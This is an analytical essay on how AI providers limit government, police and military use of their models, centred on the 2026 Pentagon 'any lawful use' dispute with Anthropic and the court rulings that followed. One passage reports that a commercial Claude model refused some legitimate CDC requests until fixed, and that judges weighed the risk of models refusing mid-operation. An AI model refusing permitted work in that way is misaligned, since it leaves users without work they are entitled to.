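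OpenAI also permits help with targeting, subject to "heightened scrutiny". Its reviewers should consider what part the system plays in choosing targets, how close its output is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. OpenAI can also support intelligence operations, investigations and offensive military operations. It declines to distinguish offence from defence because the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose. This is a fair point about, say, breaking into a server to stop an attack coming from it. But without that distinction, an outsider can't predict from the principles which operations OpenAI will support.

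The exclusion on evading oversight covers genocide, war crimes and other gross violations of human rights, as well as more ordinary misconduct, such as using AI to get around an audit or an approval requirement. This may be the most useful of the limits for people in democracies, since an agency can break an audit rule without doing anything a court would call a gross violation.

OpenAI is also flexible about which governments it works with. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, and acknowledges that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not be decisive on its own. OpenAI will also weigh respect for human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular deployment, and it may narrow or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from the principles.

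### Precedents that only one side can challenge

Because the principles leave so many terms open to interpretation, OpenAI's decisions will determine what they mean. OpenAI plans to build internal "case law" from those decisions, which has advantages over judging each case without a record of earlier ones. A team that approved a system for one government would have to explain why it refused a similar system to another, and staff who joined later could read what their predecessors had decided.

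Unlike OpenAI's reviews, common law cases also have two sides, and the loser can usually appeal, so somebody has a reason to challenge a bad precedent whichever side it favours. A police force that OpenAI turns down can complain, offer more safeguards or apply again, but when OpenAI approves a system for tracking suspects, the people police will track don't learn of the decision and can't challenge it. Mistaken refusals are therefore more likely to be corrected than mistaken approvals, and over the years the precedents will probably drift towards approval even if every reviewer is careful.

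OpenAI could reduce this drift by assigning someone to argue for the people a project would expose and letting that person appeal. Some courts that hear intelligence cases in secret do something similar. The American surveillance court, for example, can appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy when the government is otherwise the only party.

### Microsoft's silence and Europe's list

Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* bans facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". The words "or for" extend the ban to contractors. The ban also covers verifying identities, so, read literally, it stops a sheriff's office from letting staff unlock a door with their faces. It does not mention federal agencies such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Those agencies must still follow the rest of the code, which requires customers to get special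 approval to identify people by their faces and a person's valid consent to track them persistently.

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on it. Microsoft's 2024 *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, which covered a specialised face-analysis service, went further than the company's general code does now. It barred American police departments from the whole service and police everywhere from using live facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings.

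Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* observed that police outside the United States might still have more options, although Microsoft's code required consent before anyone identified a person. Microsoft had also refused a California police department's request for live facial recognition on body-worn cameras. Outsiders can learn more from one reported case like this than from a general rule.

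The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out detailed exceptions for police. They may use live facial recognition in public places to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law permitting this. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, but in an emergency police may start first and must then apply within 24 hours. The Act also lets police use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, if objective facts already link that person to it.

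Microsoft's rule for American police has no exceptions, while the European rules do. But people in Europe can read those exceptions, campaign against them and rely on a judge to apply them. Microsoft's rule leaves out federal agencies, so an American who wants to know whether the FBI may use facial recognition on the company's services has to guess what Microsoft meant by the omission and whether it has approved those agencies.

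### The contractors Anthropic turned down

In September 2025, US officials complained about Anthropic's refusal to make exceptions to its usage limits. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials said anonymously that the limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. They worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons and using vague terms so it could interpret them broadly. One said the company was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Anthropic declined to comment.

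The complaint about vagueness is partly right. Albergotti noted that Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, while OpenAI banned only "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that police could monitor people lawfully. However, the clause Gizmodo quoted from Anthropic's policy forbade tracking a person's location or communications without consent. The rule is broad, but an agent who wants to track a suspect's phone can easily see that it applies. It was harder for a contractor to work out which other police tasks were still allowed after Anthropic deleted its list that month.

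The evidence for selective enforcement is weak. Anthropic had banned covert tracking since 2023, well before the Trump administration took office, and Albergotti described its position as long-standing. The exceptions it announced in 2024 were for foreign intelligence, so refusing to extend them to domestic surveillance was at least consistent. Albergotti did not report that the officials cited any customer that had received better treatment. But outsiders can't compare confidential contracts, so the officials could not have proved their suspicion even if it were true, and Anthropic could not easily disprove it.

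Anthropic's refusals mattered more than usual because some contractors could not simply switch to a competitor. According to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work. Albergotti also pointed out that an agency might pay for access and only then discover that it could not use the model as planned. A clear public list of what Anthropic would and would not consider for each kind of agency would have helped the contractors and given the company an answer to the charge of political bias.

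### Could the provider defend the exception in public?

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. Applied to usage policies, the test is whether a provider could openly state an exception, and its reasons, to the people the exception could be used against. Those people need not agree. A legislature, for example, can tell burglars that search warrants exist and why, even if they object.

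Anthropic's old exception for missing persons is acceptable because the company published it and most people would want the police to look for them if they went missing. But some missing people have left on purpose, perhaps to escape a violent partner, and could reasonably object if the police passed on their address. Publishing the exception lets people raise such objections, and the provider can answer this one by requiring the police to confirm that an adult is safe without telling anyone where they are.

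The foreign intelligence exception does moderately well. Anthropic could tell people abroad that it helps American agencies look for sabotage and trafficking, and in effect it has. But it has not said whether this includes searching the messages of people not suspected of anything, which is what ordinary people there would most want to know.

Suppose instead that a provider secretly lets an immigration agency use its model to identify people who criticise the agency online. This exception fails the test because the provider could not explain it to the critics, since the only honest explanation is that the agency wants to know who they are.

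The main argument against disclosure is that some operations must stay secret. If a provider announces that a particular agency is using its model to read a particular group's messages, the group will change how it communicates, and an informant may be in danger. Even a general notice that a model can now transcribe a rare dialect well enough for intelligence work would warn the few people who speak it.

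This reply justifies keeping individual cases and some technical details secret, but rarely a whole category. Wiretaps still work even though suspects have known for generations that police can tap phones. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy may keep secrets if the public can openly decide what kinds of secret to allow. A provider that hides a category because people would object to it keeps the public from making that decision.

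Governments already publish general information about surveillance without disclosing the details of individual cases. The US federal courts publish a yearly report on wiretaps in criminal investigations, which gives the number of orders and the offences involved. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish annual figures on police use of live facial recognition, without sensitive operational data. An AI provider could keep a similar public register of its exceptions. For each one, it could state which rule it relaxed, for what type of agency and purpose, whose data the agency may analyse, what safeguards apply and how many customers have the exception.

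Companies can disclose some of their work with governments. When OpenAI announced its principles, it named eight countries with which it had set up cyber defence partnerships in the previous month. Defensive work is easy to advertise, but The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon contract, and that a spokesperson asked for specific language sent links to earlier public statements.

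A register of categories would not satisfy both demands by itself. A provider could write an entry as broad as "national security analysis", and people could hardly tell whether it affected them. Entries would have to be narrow enough for readers to recognise their own situation, such as "searching stored messages of people abroad who are not under individual suspicion". Even then, someone independent would have to see the secret cases to confirm that they fall within the published entries.

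The overseer of an intelligence agency would normally be a parliamentary committee, a court or an inspector general with a security clearance. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) announced an initiative to help such bodies develop the expertise and tools to oversee government use of AI. Under OpenAI's existing principles, the company should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use. If OpenAI applies that rule strictly, it will have to refuse some agencies whose governments it regards as allies, because their overseers answer to the people they are supposed to oversee.

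Police forces have a weaker claim to secrecy than intelligence agencies do. They usually buy equipment through public procurement, and many of their cases end in open court. A provider could normally name each force that has an exception and publish the terms, withholding only the details of live investigations. Residents could then take their objections to the city council that pays for the contract.

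## The argument that any lawful use should be allowed

A government agency that doesn't want to negotiate exceptions one at a time can ask for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for everything the law allows, with no further limits from the provider. In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided to put this clause in every AI contract. Anthropic refused to accept it for two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then blacklisted the company, and two federal courts have since issued opposite rulings on whether the government could do that.

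### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than Anthropic's public policy. Those terms came to permit foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025, when it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

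That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI now made possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

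On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract through which the department buys AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that language. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

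The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but the negotiations failed.

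OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The contract nevertheless permits "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

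### What the California court decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The second went directly to the appeals court because Congress gave that court sole authority to review designations under one of the two statutes.

Under Section 3252, the statute in the California case, a supply chain risk exists when an "adversary" could sabotage a national security system, secretly add harmful functions to it or similarly undermine it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto". Lin held that the statute deals with covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a company an adversary.

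Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. But the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk until after the dispute reached the press. Lin found a due process violation too, because the government had given Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

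Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and did not rule on its argument that the government had discriminated against a viewpoint. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another AI supplier.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

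Much depends on the word "manipulate", which the majority took to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading treats an ordinary licence term as a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued similarly in dissent. Because the word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 Act refers to "any person", where the older statute refers to an "adversary". But "any person" includes spies and saboteurs, so the phrase doesn't settle which conduct the Act covers.

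The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It also held that Anthropic could no longer complain about the lack of advance notice, because the company had since seen the government's reasons, responded to them and lost.

The two readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of Section 3252. The findings about speech are harder to reconcile. Lin also reviewed the president's order and the ban on contractors' dealings, both announced in posts that attacked Anthropic's ideology, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Still, both courts considered Michael's memorandum, and Lin found evidence of retaliation in its complaints about Anthropic's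 conduct in the press, while the D.C. Circuit found ample support for a security decision.

Neither court had to decide whether the surveillance Anthropic refused to support would have been legal, or whether its two restrictions were wise.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably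 agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 Act stands and the one under Section 3252 does not.

### The case for making lawfulness the only limit

Hegseth's announcement contained the core of the Pentagon's argument, which was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

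1. Elected institutions make the law, so the law expresses the public's decision about what the state may do.
2. The law already prohibits the abuses that providers fear.
3. A supplier that can veto a lawful use could fail the state in an emergency.
4. Lawfulness should therefore be the only limit on how a government uses a model.

Defenders of this argument can accept that companies may act on moral objections. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to a supplier of essential AI taking the business while keeping control over lawful military uses. This version is harder to answer than Hegseth's because it leaves Anthropic free to decline the work.

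### Who writes the law

The executive branch writes many of the rules that govern soldiers and spies. Any president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, which regulates much of American intelligence gathering. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, and can amend it without a vote in Congress. An "any lawful use" clause therefore lets the government, as the customer, set some of the limits on its own conduct. The requirement to include the clause also came from a Pentagon memorandum, not a statute.

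The president is elected too, so these rules have some democratic backing. But a legislature debates a bill in public, and the minority can oppose it before it passes. A president can issue an executive order without warning and may not be bound by it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. People who read the published order could therefore be wrong about which rules were in force.

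### What the law allows, and who interprets it

The second premise fails for at least one kind of monitoring, the use of phone location records that agencies buy from data brokers without a warrant. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant to search Americans' records. It said it had allowed such searches only five times in two and a half years. That is real restraint, but it was the agency's own policy. A model that could describe the weekly routine of every phone's owner would remove the practical reason to search rarely.

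OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. If the law prohibits everything Anthropic had in mind, Anthropic's ban would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it was entitled to do. If the law permits some of it, the second premise is false. The Pentagon's best reply is that even a redundant ban would burden officers, who would have to worry about how a company might interpret a vague phrase. Wittes, who defended Anthropic's right to set the limit, also thought the limit was unclear. The dispute is therefore largely about who interprets the rules.

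Under an "any lawful use" clause, the user mostly decides what is lawful. At the Pentagon, lawyers make that decision, often in classified opinions, and the supplier may never learn which use they approved. The NSA's phone records programme illustrates the problem. From 2006 a secret court ordered phone companies to give the agency records of millions of Americans' calls. The statute covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the government persuaded the court that the whole collection was relevant because some of the records in it would be. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court in New York held that the statute had never authorised the programme.

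Suppose an AI company had signed an "any lawful use" contract with the NSA in 2010, and the agency had asked it to help analyse those records. The agency could have truthfully said that judges had approved the programme, and the company would have had no contractual reason to refuse. A ban on mass domestic surveillance would have given the company one, as long as it knew what the agency was doing.

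### Whether a supplier could fail the state in an emergency

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". This would be a decisive objection if Anthropic could do it, but Anthropic gave the California court uncontested evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. By the end of the case, the government no longer claimed otherwise.

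A model may also refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave this risk a lot of weight. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also pointed out that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic would train them.

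The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, but no test can cover every situation in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Competing models are black boxes too, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. A supplier can sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that refuses an order at a critical moment.

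The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with this fear. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, and can update the software that checks for breaches of its red lines. On that description, OpenAI has more technical control over a model in use than Anthropic had.

The worry about delay is more convincing. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If a swarm of drones is approaching a base, the commander can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. But the two sides could have agreed on emergency exceptions in advance, or the Pentagon could have kept Claude out of any weapon that might need to fire without human approval. Emergencies give much less reason to drop the restriction on surveillance,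 because it is hard to think of one that would require monitoring the whole population before anyone could call Anthropic. When intelligence surveillance of a particular target is urgent, American law already lets the attorney general approve it at once and apply to a court within seven days.

A supplier has a veto only when the customer cannot replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but officials had complained in 2025 that Claude was sometimes the only leading model cleared for top secret work. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to want a second supplier and a long notice period. Unlike an "any lawful use" clause, both would also protect it if a supplier went bankrupt or suffered a cyberattack.

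### What legislatures and courts do better than companies

Supporters of the clause could reply that legislatures can close the gaps. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying much of the data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. A provider that bans the analysis of purchased data thus imposes on its customers a rule that failed to become law.

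That is awkward for providers, but the ban limits only what an agency can do with one company's product. The agency may still buy the data and analyse it with other software. The phone records case also suggests that legislatures are slow to close gaps in the law when the practice is secret. Congress acted nine years after the first order, and only because of a leak.

Courts hear both sides and allow appeals, which a company's internal review doesn't offer the people affected. But a court can rule only if someone is able to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. People who cannot find out whether an agency is watching them will often fail this test.

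Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A law that permits the police to use tear gas does not oblige every chemical company to sell it to them. The premises do support a more modest rule that a supplier should state its limits before it signs and not interfere in operations afterwards. Anthropic's two restrictions meet that standard, because they were in its terms from the beginning. Its conduct after the American operation in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is more debatable. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. A customer has a fair reason to switch suppliers if its current one questions individual missions.

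### A ban and a promise to obey the law

A provider can write a red line as a ban that applies whether or not the law allows the use, or as a promise by the customer to obey existing law. The promise makes lawbreaking a breach of contract, so the provider can end the agreement without waiting for a prosecutor, but it gives no protection against uses the law permits.

The contract language OpenAI first published reads mostly like a promise to obey the law, although OpenAI announced its red lines as bans. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", where the authorities are the Constitution, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. This most naturally means that monitoring counts as constrained if it complies with those rules. The contract also bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons on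 their own, but only where the law or "Department policy" requires a human to be in control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a person to approve each strike, so this clause may forbid very little.

Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral critic, since he headed a competitor that had just lost its government business, but the published wording supports much of his complaint.

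Within days, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance limits in its agreement with the Pentagon. The amendment forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. Agencies consider it legal to buy and search such data, so at least part of the ban appears to go beyond the law. The Pentagon accepted the amendment three days after blacklisting Anthropic for insisting on a limit that went beyond the law.

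The amendment can still be interpreted in different ways. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a Pentagon lawyer could read as limiting the ban to what the law already prohibits. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may exclude from the ban Americans' messages that an agency collects while monitoring foreigners. "U.S. persons" normally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in the United States might have no protection, although OpenAI's July principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction.

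| Contract term | May the Pentagon analyse lawfully bought records of Americans' movements? | May it let the model direct a weapon without human control if its policy changes to allow this? |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" | Yes | Yes, unless another law forbids it |
| Anthropic's two restrictions | Not if this amounts to mass surveillance | No, if the weapon is lethal |
| OpenAI, 27 February | Probably | Disputed |
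| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | Not deliberately | Disputed |

The "disputed" entries concern what happens when the rules change. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later, looser law would not change what the contract allows. The excerpts it published only partly support this. They cite Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 2023, but the clause about "Department policy" has no date, and a reference to "the FISA Act of 1978" would ordinarily include later amendments. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question. OpenAI also argues that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon from the cloud. This limit doesn't depend on how anyone reads the law, but it would no longer apply if the company agreed to install its models on military hardware.

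### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

A government that cannot get the terms it wants is free to buy elsewhere. Lin's preliminary order in March expressly allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. Punishing the company is different because it affects what the company can sell to other customers and discourages other suppliers from refusing the government's terms.

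One way to distinguish them is to ask whether a measure would make sense if the government wanted only to avoid relying on Claude. Ending the contract clearly would. Keeping Claude out of weapons and intelligence systems that other contractors build also seems reasonable, since the Pentagon would otherwise depend on Claude indirectly. But the president's order also covered agencies such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no part in military operations. Hegseth's ban, read literally, would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to run its payroll.

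The government later retreated from the widest reading. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By then, the announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban when Lin ruled in August.

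The threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act raises different issues. Compulsion would have overridden the company's moral objections, but it would have done so under a statute that Congress passed, and it would have made the government openly responsible for the result. The threat also contradicts the designation, because a government prepared to force a company to supply its military can hardly believe that the company is likely to sabotage it.

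The D.C. Circuit's majority would probably object that judges are badly placed to tell caution from spite in national security decisions. It accepted that the secretary could make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Such a review would take time and might miss a dangerous use, but the Pentagon could have begun by telling its contractors which systems must not include Claude. Lin found nothing in the record showing that the Pentagon had considered any less intrusive measure, though Section 3252 required it to.

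The ruling also affects the companies that replace Anthropic. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk "being designated a national security threat". The provider's claim to set its own limits was based on the assumption that a customer who disagreed would go to a competitor. If the government can blacklist any company that refuses its terms, competitors have a strong reason to accept them, and the people a red line protects may find no supplier willing to keep it. OpenAI's amended ban on domestic surveillance also restricts by contract how the Pentagon may use a model, so under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act, a future secretary could object to the ban and threaten OpenAI with the same designation.

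## When a government's law conflicts with human rights standards

The American dispute over "any lawful use" took place in a country with elections, courts that sometimes rule against the government, and newspapers that reported the dispute. In a one-party state, the same clause would let the police use a model for whatever the party had authorised. A provider that sells in many countries therefore needs some way to judge whether a law is acceptable, as well as what it permits. Human rights standards offer one, but states wrote them mainly for states, and they give companies much less guidance.

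### The tests for interfering with a right

No emergency justifies torture. Most other rights, including privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, are qualified, which means that a state may interfere with them if it has a good enough reason. Human rights courts and committees generally ask four questions about the interference:

1. Does it have a basis in law? The law must be public, and clear enough for people to foresee when officials may use it.
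2. Does it have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting public health? Keeping a party in office is not one.
3. Is it necessary? It isn't if something less intrusive would work about as well.
4. Is it proportionate? The expected benefit has to justify the harm to the people affected.

A measure has to pass all four tests. If police with a warrant have a model search a suspected kidnapper's messages for the victim's location, the search passes easily. A statute might also authorise them to search the messages of everyone in the city, and the aim would still be to save a life, but they could probably have started with the phones that were near the scene. The wider search therefore fails the necessity test, and probably the proportionality test too.

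Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. The UN Human Rights Committee explained in 1988 that interference can be arbitrary even when the law authorizes it, and that any interference must be reasonable in the circumstances.

The committee applied this in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994). Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights activist, complained about Tasmania's criminal code, which punished sex between men. The law was valid, though the police had not used it for years. Tasmania defended it as a way to protect morals and prevent the spread of HIV. The committee found that the law interfered with Toonen's privacy merely by being in force, and that criminalizing gay sex was not a reasonable or proportionate way to prevent HIV. It therefore concluded that Australia had violated Article 17. Tasmania repealed the law in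 1997.

The committee reads tests of necessity and proportionality into the word "arbitrary" in Article 17. Neither test appears in the article's text, whereas the Covenant's article on free expression requires restrictions to be necessary. The committee has applied both tests for decades, although a government could argue from this difference in wording that the drafters meant to leave states more freedom over privacy.

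### What companies are supposed to do

Under Principle 11 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any harm they are involved in. This responsibility applies whether or not the state meets its own obligations. It also goes beyond obeying national law, so a company that helped with an abuse can't excuse itself by showing that the abuse was legal.

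Principle 13 distinguishes between causing or contributing to harm and being linked to it. A provider that builds a tool for the secret police to find dissidents contributes to the harm those dissidents suffer. If the secret police instead use the provider's ordinary transcription service without its knowledge, the harm is only "directly linked" to the service. The provider should try to prevent the harm in both cases, but only a company that caused or contributed to harm is expected to help remedy it, through compensation or other means.

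Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. It should use the leverage it has, or try to gain some if it has none, perhaps by acting with competitors. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would harm people's rights. A company that stays should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and should accept the legal and reputational consequences.

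Principle 23 covers conflicting laws and is the vaguest of the four. Companies should obey all applicable laws, respect human rights everywhere, and "seek ways to honour" human rights principles when the law conflicts with them. Under the United Nations commentary, they should do this as far as the circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate their efforts. They should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as they would the risk of breaking the law.

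Principle 23 doesn't settle whether a company should obey an unjust order. Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale interviewed company lawyers and reviewed the international rules for *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards*, and found no hierarchy that determines which requirement prevails.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The 2011 edition asks companies to honour international standards as far as they can without violating domestic law, so an express legal order takes precedence. People can complain about a company to a government office called a National Contact Point, which has no enforcement powers. These offices have not been entirely consistent. In the four complaints about conflicting law that Smit and colleagues found, they left the enforcement of local law to local authorities, but the Canadian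 office added that a company must meet the higher standard where local law and international standards differ.

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, investors and human rights groups, is more practical. It accepts that companies operate under local law and focuses on how they should handle government demands for data or censorship. For example, it says companies should insist on proper legal procedure and interpret demands narrowly. These steps have an effect because, as Smit and colleagues report, officials do not always follow their own procedures, and a company without a good process can hand over more than the law requires.

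These standards largely do not bind companies. The UN principles expressly create no new obligations in international law, the OECD Guidelines are recommendations, and the Global Network Initiative covers only companies that choose to join. National law imposes some binding duties. France, for example, requires its largest companies to identify and prevent serious human rights abuses in their operations. A provider can also make the standards binding on a customer by writing them into a contract.

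### When the law permits the abuse

Suppose a parliament authorises the interior ministry to record and analyse every phone call in a restive province for two years, and the ministry asks a provider for a model that can transcribe and search the calls. The programme has a basis in law, and preventing attacks is a legitimate aim. The ministry would still have to show why warrants against suspects would not be enough, and why it needs to monitor the whole province for two years.

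A provider might not succeed in arguing to a government ministry that human rights standards forbid all bulk collection. According to JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies*, the experts consider the spread of surveillance without reasonable suspicion an unnecessary and disproportionate interference with rights. But in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception can be compatible with privacy if independent safeguards apply at every stage, although it found that Britain's safeguards had fallen short.

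The provider faces no legal dilemma, whatever the right answer about the programme, because it can obey the law and respect the callers' rights by declining to sell the model. The UN human rights office tells companies to follow the higher standard in such cases. The provider would lose only the contract and possibly the ministry's goodwill.

OpenAI's position on this kind of case is unclear. In a letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance, along with torture and genocide, as examples of the "illegal activity" it prohibits. A parliament can make mass surveillance legal, so "illegal" is as ambiguous here as "unauthorized" is in OpenAI's national security principles. If "illegal" means contrary to international standards, no parliament can lift the ban, but if it means contrary to local law, the ministry's statute lifts it.

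### When the law requires the abuse

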